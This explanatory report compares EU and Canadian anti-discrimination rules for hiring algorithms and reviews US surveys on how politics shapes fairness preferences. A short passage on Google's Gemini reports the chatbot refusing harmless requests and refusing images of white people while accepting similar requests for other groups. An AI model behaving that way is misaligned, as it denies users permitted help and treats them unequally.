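Discrimination law usually applies after someone has lost a job or a loan. The AI Act adds duties that apply earlier. The provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that develops it, must examine the training, validation and testing data for biases likely to endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law forbids. It must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases.

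Meding points out that the AI Act does not define bias and regulates a system's input data more than its decisions. Its main rule on biased outputs covers only systems that keep learning after release, because their results can become new training data. Providers must document the metrics they use to measure potentially discriminatory impacts, but the Act does not prescribe a fairness metric or a maximum gap between groups. A CV tool that selects 50 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B might therefore comply with the Act and still discriminate indirectly.

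European standards bodies are working on the details. The standard on bias will cover design choices as well as data, according to the German standards institute's entry for a draft dated November 2026 (DIN, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). It includes bias that providers and users consider unwanted "according to their specification", which suggests that companies will keep much of the choice over which bias counts as unwanted. *Standardised bias?* explains that agreement is difficult because even technical experts dispute what bias and fairness mean.

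The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules for hiring, credit scoring and similar uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. The legislators explained that technical standards and national enforcement arrangements were late.

A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt from the rules until its design changes significantly. Systems for public authorities, including welfare tools like Amsterdam's Smart Check, must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by digital-rights groups, objects that the delay encourages companies to release systems before the deadline. The discrimination directives apply in the meantime, but a rejected applicant will not have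 the AI Act's documentation.

### Sensitive data and Article 4a

EU data-protection law complicates testing a tool's results by ethnicity, because it generally forbids using data on ethnicity and other "special categories" such as religion, health and sexual orientation. Since 27 July 2026, Article 4a of the AI Act has allowed companies to use these data to detect and correct bias. Sex and age are not special categories, so employers can compare results for men and women under ordinary data-protection rules.

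The original Act gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a extends it to organisations that use those systems, and to developers and users of other AI. The use must be strictly necessary, and the organisation must meet six conditions:

- It cannot do the job effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data.
- It limits reuse of the data and protects them with state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation, which replaces identifying details with codes.
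- It controls and documents access, so that only authorised people bound by confidentiality can see the data.
- It does not pass the data to other parties or let them have access.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or at the end of the retention period if that comes first.
- It records why it needed these data and why other data would not have been enough.

The ban on sharing could make hiring software harder to test, because the employer has the applicants' details while the vendor understands the model. Read literally, the ban prevents the employer from sending ethnic data to the vendor or an outside auditor, so the employer may have to run the tests itself. The duty to delete the data also makes it harder to check later whether a correction still works. Such checks can matter, because Smart Check's bias reversed between testing and live use.

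Article 4a does not require users, or developers of systems that are not high-risk, to look for bias. It also does not change discrimination law. An employer may use ethnicity data to find a faulty input and retrain a model, but may lower the cut-off for one ethnic group only within the limits on positive action.

The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor were concerned about how far the permission would reach. In a joint opinion of 20 January 2026, they recommended a clearly limited scope, robust safeguards and a test of strict necessity, according to the National Law Review. The Commission had proposed a test of simple necessity, but Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the Council and Parliament both raised it to strict necessity.

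EDRi still objects that advanced AI can re-identify people from pseudonymised data, and that authorities will struggle to detect misuse in systems that most of the Act's other rules don't cover. These worries are reasonable, but without data on ethnicity an employer may never discover that its tool is rejecting good applicants from a minority.

### *Andrews* and *Fraser*

Section 15 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms guarantees everyone equality before and under the law, and the law's equal protection and benefit, without discrimination. The Supreme Court of Canada first interpreted the section in *Andrews v. Law Society of British Columbia* (1989). Mark Andrews, a British citizen and permanent resident of Canada, met every requirement for practising law in British Columbia except Canadian citizenship.

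The Court struck down the citizenship requirement and rejected the idea that a law is equal if it treats similar people alike. Justice McIntyre pointed out that this test would have justified the "separate but equal" doctrine of *Plessy v. Ferguson*. He wrote that identical treatment "may frequently produce serious inequality", and defined discrimination to include burdens that nobody intended.

*Fraser v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2020) showed how the Supreme Court of Canada would treat a neutral rule. *Andrews* had not, because the citizenship rule openly distinguished between people. Joanne Fraser and two other women were officers in the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) who had children in the 1990s. According to the Court's *Case in Brief* (2020), the RCMP would not let them work part-time. In December 1997 it began to allow job-sharing, in which two or three officers split one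 full-time job.

Slaw's *Supreme Court Clarifies Law on Adverse Effect Discrimination* explains that officers who had taken unpaid leave or been suspended could later buy back pension credit for the time they missed, but officers who shared a job could not. The rule did not mention sex, but from 2010 to 2014 every officer who shared a job was a woman, and most did so to look after children.

Six of the nine judges ruled for the women. They asked two questions:

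1. Does the law, openly or through its effects, create a distinction based on a protected characteristic?
2. Does it impose a burden or deny a benefit in a way that reinforces, perpetuates or worsens a disadvantage?

If both answers are yes, the government must justify the law, which it failed to do in *Fraser*. Claimants do not have to prove intent, meet a fixed statistical threshold or show that the law harms every member of the group. The government argued that the officers had chosen to share jobs, but Justice Abella replied that unequal childcare duties shape such choices.

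Justices Brown and Rowe dissented. They saw job-sharing as an attempt to help parents, and did not think it was discriminatory merely because it failed to remove all of their disadvantage. Justice Côté thought the plan distinguished between people based on caregiving, not sex. Brown and Rowe later wrote for a five-to-four majority in *R. v. Sharma* (2022), stressing that claimants must show that the law itself created or contributed to the unequal effect.

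Suppose a Canadian government agency uses the 700-place score, and B is a disadvantaged ethnic group. The selection rates of 50 and 20 per cent would be strong evidence on the first question. The agency might cite *Sharma* and reply that the score only reflected a difference that schools had created. But the RCMP had not created the unequal division of childcare either, and its pension rule turned that inequality into smaller pensions, much as the agency's cut-off turns unequal schooling into fewer jobs. The answer to the second question would probably also favour B, since losing jobs can deepen a group's disadvantage. The agency would then have to justify the score, and good evidence that it predicts job performance would help. If B were a prosperous group, the same selection rates might not amount to discrimination.

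### One hiring tool in Europe and Canada

The Charter applies to governments, but provincial laws such as Ontario's Human Rights Code also forbid unintended discrimination by private employers, as the Human Rights Legal Support Centre's *Supreme Court of Canada clarifies the law on adverse effect discrimination* notes. The leading case on hiring standards, *Meiorin* (1999), came from British Columbia. Tawney Meiorin had fought forest fires for three years when she lost her job because she took 49 seconds too long to run 2.5 kilometres. About 35 per cent of women passed the fitness tests on their first attempt, compared with 65 to 70 per cent of men. The Supreme Court ruled for her because the government had not shown that a firefighter needed to run that fast to work safely. An employer defending such a standard must prove that accommodating the people it excludes would cause undue hardship.

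The table applies these rules to a private employer's CV-scoring tool, where A and B are ethnic groups and B is disadvantaged.

| What the employer does | European Union | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Uses one cut-off that selects 50% of A and 20% of B | Lawful if the score is an appropriate and necessary way to find good workers | Lawful if the score is reasonably necessary and accommodating those it excludes would cause undue hardship |
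| Tests the results by ethnicity | Lawful under the conditions of Article 4a | Generally lawful, subject to privacy law |
| Adopts another single score with a smaller gap before anyone applies | Generally lawful, and required if it serves the aim as well | Lawful, and probably required unless it causes undue hardship |
| Gives B priority in ties | Possible if B is under-represented and a recruiter considers each candidate individually | Lawful within a properly designed programme to help a disadvantaged group |
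| Sets a lower cut-off for B | Very probably unlawful | Possibly lawful within such a programme |

Canadian employers have more freedom to favour B because the Charter and many human rights codes expressly protect programmes that help disadvantaged groups. They may also have to give up more accuracy. The alternative score, for example, raises B's places from 200 to 250 and lowers expected successes from 560 to 555. In Europe, as in New Jersey, a court would have to decide whether such a small loss matters. A Canadian employer would have to argue that losing five successes out of 560 is an undue hardship, which would be difficult unless each failure were very costly or dangerous.

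## How closely the choice of rule follows party politics

In the United States the parties appear to have taken sides. A Republican administration is trying to end liability for unintended effects, while the attorneys general of California, New York and a dozen other states have promised to enforce it. If fairness rules reflect political commitments, a person's politics should predict which rule they choose for an algorithm, and several survey experiments have tested this.

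### Parity and inputs

Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, recruited 100 American online workers for a test about crime prediction and another 100 for a test about skin cancer prediction. Each question showed the race, sex and true outcome of ten imaginary people, and the predictions two equally accurate algorithms made about them. Participants picked the more discriminatory algorithm. After at most 20 questions, the researchers could usually tell which of four fairness measures best explained a person's choices. Demographic parity best explained the choices of 80 per cent of participants in the crime test and 73 per cent in the cancer test. No other measure did so for more than 4 per cent.

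In the crime test, demographic parity matched the answers of 80 per cent of liberals and 74 per cent of conservatives. Only about a fifth of participants were conservative, so one person's answers could account for nearly the whole difference. But nobody had to give up accuracy for parity, and selection rates are probably the easiest measure to compare in a picture of ten people. When the researchers showed smaller groups the figures for all four measures, parity still matched the answers of 17 of 20 people in the crime test but only 9 of 20 in the cancer test.

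Politics mattered more when researchers asked about a system's inputs. In *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), Grgić-Hlača, Weller and colleagues asked 329 Americans to rate, on a seven-point scale, how fair it would be to use each of eight facts about a defendant in bail decisions. The average rating rose by 0.236 points for each of the four steps from "very liberal" to "very conservative", or almost one point in total. Age, sex, race and education had no significant effect on the average.

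People of every political leaning ranked the inputs in nearly the same order of fairness, with the current charge and adult record near the top and race and sex at the bottom. Conservatives were more willing to judge defendants by their records, and the largest political differences concerned juvenile offences. People who had attended a bail hearing rated the juvenile-offence inputs at least two-thirds of a point lower than others did, about the same difference as two steps on the political scale.

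### Equal treatment against equal impact

The most direct test comes from Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues (2025), in *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States*. They asked 1,975 adults, matched to the American population by age, sex and ethnicity, to choose between two algorithms for lending, insurance or health care. The equal-treatment algorithm ignored protected characteristics and was more accurate, while the equal-impact algorithm reduced the gap between groups. Each person made 12 choices, with the details varied at random.

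Participants chose equal impact 53.5 per cent of the time. The estimated probability of choosing it was 66 per cent for Democrats, 54 per cent for independents and 33 per cent for Republicans. Someone who guessed a person's choice from their party alone would therefore be right about two times in three, compared with one in two for a coin toss.

Members of both parties also responded to the loss of accuracy. Republicans were evenly divided when equal impact reduced accuracy by five percentage points, and Democrats switched to equal treatment when the reduction was 20 points. In a second experiment, 594 people compared loan algorithms described with counts instead of abstract percentages. In one version, the equal-treatment algorithm wrongly refused 5 of every 100 qualified men and 25 of every 100 qualified women. The party gap hardly changed, with a 66 per cent probability of choosing equal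 impact for Democrats and 34 per cent for Republicans. But the overall probability fell from 83 per cent when equal impact reduced accuracy by two points to 15 per cent when it reduced accuracy by 15 points. That difference is about twice as large as the one between the parties, although its size depends on the range of accuracy losses the researchers chose.

In the two-group example with 700 places, equalising true-positive rates would lower overall accuracy from 71 to about 68 per cent and close a 29-point gap in wrongful rejections. Judging by these experiments, most Americans, including perhaps half of Republicans, would accept that trade-off. However, equalising the rates would require a lower cut-off for group B. In the second experiment, participants read that the equal-impact algorithm made "adjustments", which could mean anything from better data to a separate cut-off for each group.

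### Priority for a disadvantaged group

People react differently when they know that an algorithm favours a group. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 598 Americans about hiring and 595 about bail. Some read about an algorithm that ignored group membership. Others read about one that, among people with similar records, gave priority to groups that had historically suffered discrimination, much like giving B the whole middle band in the 1,000-place example. A third version favoured historically privileged groups, and a control version didn't say how the algorithm treated groups.

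On average, people in both settings liked the group-blind algorithm best, and their politics did not affect how they rated it. In hiring, liberals rated the algorithm that favoured disadvantaged groups about as highly as the group-blind one, while conservatives rated it as unfair as the one that favoured privileged groups. After allowing for other factors, however, the type of algorithm accounted for 14 to 19 per cent of the variation in ratings, while the interaction between type and politics accounted for only 2 to 3 per cent.

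For bail, the political difference in ratings of the algorithm that favoured disadvantaged groups was not statistically significant, but non-white participants rated it more favourably than white participants did. Lima and colleagues suggest that people think mainly of race when they consider criminal justice, but of several kinds of disadvantage when they consider hiring.

Conservatives are not simply more comfortable with algorithms, either. In *Predictive Algorithms and Perceptions of Fairness*, Johnson and Zhang (2025) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 4,378 American parents about a school district with too few tutors. Each parent compared an algorithm with one of four other ways of choosing pupils. Most thought the algorithm fairer, including 81 per cent of those who compared it with a lottery. Ideology made a large difference only when the alternative was to give tutors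 to children whose parents asked for them, an option many conservatives preferred.

The parents then learned that the algorithm never recommended tutors for pupils who had moved often, many of them poor, because it had no marks from their old schools. Of those who had first preferred the algorithm, 37 per cent now advised against using it. Conservatives turned against it at nearly the same rate as liberals, perhaps because the fault was missing records. Parents with no more than a high-school education were about ten percentage points more likely to turn against it than college graduates.

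| Study | What people chose or thought | Liberals or Democrats | Conservatives or Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | Choices about crime prediction that fitted demographic parity | 80% | 74% |
| Mourali and colleagues, first experiment | Equal impact over equal treatment | 66% | 33% |
| Mourali and colleagues, second experiment | Equal impact over equal treatment | 66% | 34% |
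| Johnson and Zhang | Algorithm fairer than parents' requests | 62% | 32% |
| Johnson and Zhang | Turned against the algorithm after learning of its bias | 39% | 36% |

### Setting and wording

Srivastava and colleagues also asked people to choose among three medical algorithms. One was 99 per cent accurate for men and 89 per cent for women, one was 92 per cent accurate for men and 90 per cent for women, and one was 86 per cent accurate for both. The third option is levelling down, since it is less accurate for women than either of the others. People gave more weight to accuracy when the algorithm predicted skin cancer than when it predicted the severity of flu.

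People's choice of rule also depends on what they think caused a gap. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (Tong, Jung and colleagues, 2026), 85 people, most with some technical training, rated several systems for predicting cancer in two racial groups. Participants preferred equal accuracy when they knew nothing about how well separate models worked for each race. When they learned that the separate models differed in accuracy by ten percentage points, they gave the highest average rating to a system that kept the difference. That preference was weaker when the group with the more accurate model also had more training data, an imbalance that suggested a fault in the data.

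Some of these ratings are hard to defend. Participants tended to rate a system with 95 per cent accuracy for one race and 85 per cent for the other as fairer than one with 95 per cent for both, though the second system is more accurate for one race and equally accurate for the other. They may have doubted that the second system was possible.

People also combine rules. In *I think this is fair* (2025), participants could choose among eight fairness measures or define their own. They most often chose counterfactual fairness, under which a person's result would be the same if they belonged to another group. One participant used four measures for four inputs, including equal true-positive rates for foreign workers and a conditional form of demographic parity for gender. PolicyLink's *Exploring the Divide*, a report by an American advocacy group, describes people as thinking of fairness in terms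 of opportunity, consistent rules and outcomes, with considerable overlap.

The wording of a question seems to matter less than its subject. *Who Gets What, According to Whom?* (2021) found that Americans' views on how to allocate services depended on the service and on who was answering, but that framing had limited effects, at least when the stakes were high. In the study by Lima and colleagues, telling people about historical discrimination did not significantly change their ratings of any algorithm.

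Most of this evidence is American. *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025) surveyed 300 people in the United Kingdom and found no link between their politics and a dislike of unequal life satisfaction. The study did not concern algorithms, but it is a reason not to assume that the American party gap exists elsewhere.

### Politicians, voters and judges who break the pattern

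Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed both Colorado's duty of care for AI and the law that repealed it. When he signed the first law in 2024, he objected that it regulated results regardless of intent, an objection the Trump administration later made too. He was also concerned about cost. In 2025 he backed a proposed federal pause on state AI laws. The 2024 law's main sponsor in the state senate, Robert Rodriguez, was also a Democrat, so much of Colorado's dispute took place within one party.

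A Republican president, George H. W. Bush, signed the 1991 act that wrote disparate impact into Title VII. A year earlier he had vetoed a similar bill because he thought it would push employers towards quotas, which is also the Office of Legal Counsel's main worry. The Senate passed the 1991 act by 93 votes to 5. The act also banned adjusted test scores, so large majorities of each party voted for both liability for unjustified effects and a strict rule of equal treatment. Republican officials under President Reagan had disagreed with each other in the 1980s over the Employment Service's race-adjusted test scores.

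Democratic voters are divided as well. In November 2020, about 63 per cent of Californian voters chose Joe Biden for president, and 57 per cent voted against letting the state consider race and sex again in public jobs, education and contracts. Even if everyone who opposed Biden also opposed this measure, nearly a third of Biden's voters must have voted against it too.

The Supreme Court ruled unanimously on equal treatment in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025). Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, alleged that her employer had passed her over for a promotion in favour of a lesbian, then demoted her and given her old job to a gay man. The lower courts required plaintiffs from a majority group to provide extra evidence that their employer was unusual in discriminating against the majority. The Court rejected this requirement in an opinion by Justice Jackson, a Biden appointee.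 The Biden administration had also asked the Court to set aside the lower court's judgment.

*Ames* concerned disparate treatment, and the same justices divided sharply over unequal effects in *Callais* less than a year later. Similarly, the people Lima and colleagues surveyed broadly supported a group-blind rule but disagreed about departures from it.

### Gemini's images and Executive Order 14319

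In February 2024, users of Google's chatbot Gemini posted pictures it had made of Black Vikings, a female pope, and Black and Asian soldiers in German uniforms from 1943. Google soon stopped Gemini from making pictures of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, explained that the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people when a user asked for someone walking a dog, for example, but had not made exceptions for requests where a range was clearly wrong. He said Gemini had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

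Google had aimed for a particular result, variety in the pictures. Some critics objected to a different aspect of the result, saying that the historical images were inaccurate. Other users complained of unequal treatment because Gemini refused to show white people but accepted similar requests for other groups.

President Trump used similar examples to justify Executive Order 14319, the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It describes a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American Founding Fathers, without naming Google. Under the order, federal agencies may buy only language models that meet two principles:

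- Truth-seeking requires truthful answers to factual questions, with priority for historical accuracy, and an acknowledgement of uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete.
- Ideological neutrality forbids manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

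The first principle concerns results, since an answer can be false without anyone intending it. The second concerns treatment and, for developers, intent. The two can conflict. Suppose that 12 per cent of a country's nurses are men, but an image model trained on old photographs shows men in only 2 of every 100 pictures of nurses. Raising the number to 12 would make the pictures more accurate. It might also count as "manipulation of racial or sexual representation", which the order lists among the faults of DEI. Raising it to 50 would be demographic parity for pictures, and truth-seeking gives no reason to do that. (The order itself binds only models that produce text, although its main example concerns images.)

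In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), the White House budget office (OMB) set out how agencies should apply the principles. Vendors must measure and disclose political bias in their models, according to the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*. A vendor might ask its model to praise Republican and Democratic politicians and count the refusals for each party. This test measures effects, because a difference may come from the training text without the developer intending it. But the same administration wants proof of intent before an employer is liable for a gap in hiring.

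A defender could fairly reply that the government is only a customer here and may choose what it buys, whereas Title VII binds employers. But that difference concerns what the government has the power to do, not whether an unintended gap in outcomes matters.

### Cost, trust and beliefs about discrimination

People can oppose a fairness rule simply because compliance is costly, without rejecting the idea of fairness behind it. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, has drafted a contract clause on AI. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* notes that the revised draft still requires contractors to follow the two principles. CGP (2026), an association of government contractors, calls the clause burdensome and objects that most contractors do not own the language models they use, so they cannot guarantee that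 a model is neutral. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce made similar practical complaints about Colorado's AI rules. An objection based only on cost should disappear if compliance were free, but Polis's objection to regulating results regardless of intent would remain.

Distrust of regulators can also put people on unexpected sides. EPIC, which supported strong state rules on algorithmic discrimination, opposes the federal neutrality clause. It argues that "ideological neutrality" has no definition and that officials could use their own benchmarks to put political pressure on developers. The FTC similarly objected to open-ended power when it gave up disparate-impact claims. Hickok (2026) makes nearly the opposite criticism of the budget office's guidance, that it lets vendors evaluate themselves and applies little scrutiny to existing contracts.

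Beliefs about discrimination are harder to separate from moral commitments. Two people who share a principle may want different systems because only one thinks discrimination has distorted the records. Lima and colleagues suspect that this difference in belief explains much of the political divide over algorithms that favour disadvantaged groups. In their hiring study, liberals were more likely than conservatives to name racial minorities, women, poor people and LGBTQ+ people as historically marginalised groups in the country.

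The evidence for that explanation is incomplete. Participants named these groups only after rating an algorithm, so some may have adjusted their account of history to match their rating. Participants who first read about historical discrimination rated the algorithms much as others did, perhaps because a general statement did not change their beliefs. Researchers could give people specific evidence about one employer's records, such as output figures that contradict the supervisors' ratings. If the party gap then narrowed, beliefs about the records probably explained much of it. A difference in principle would be more likely if people accepted the evidence and the gap stayed the same.
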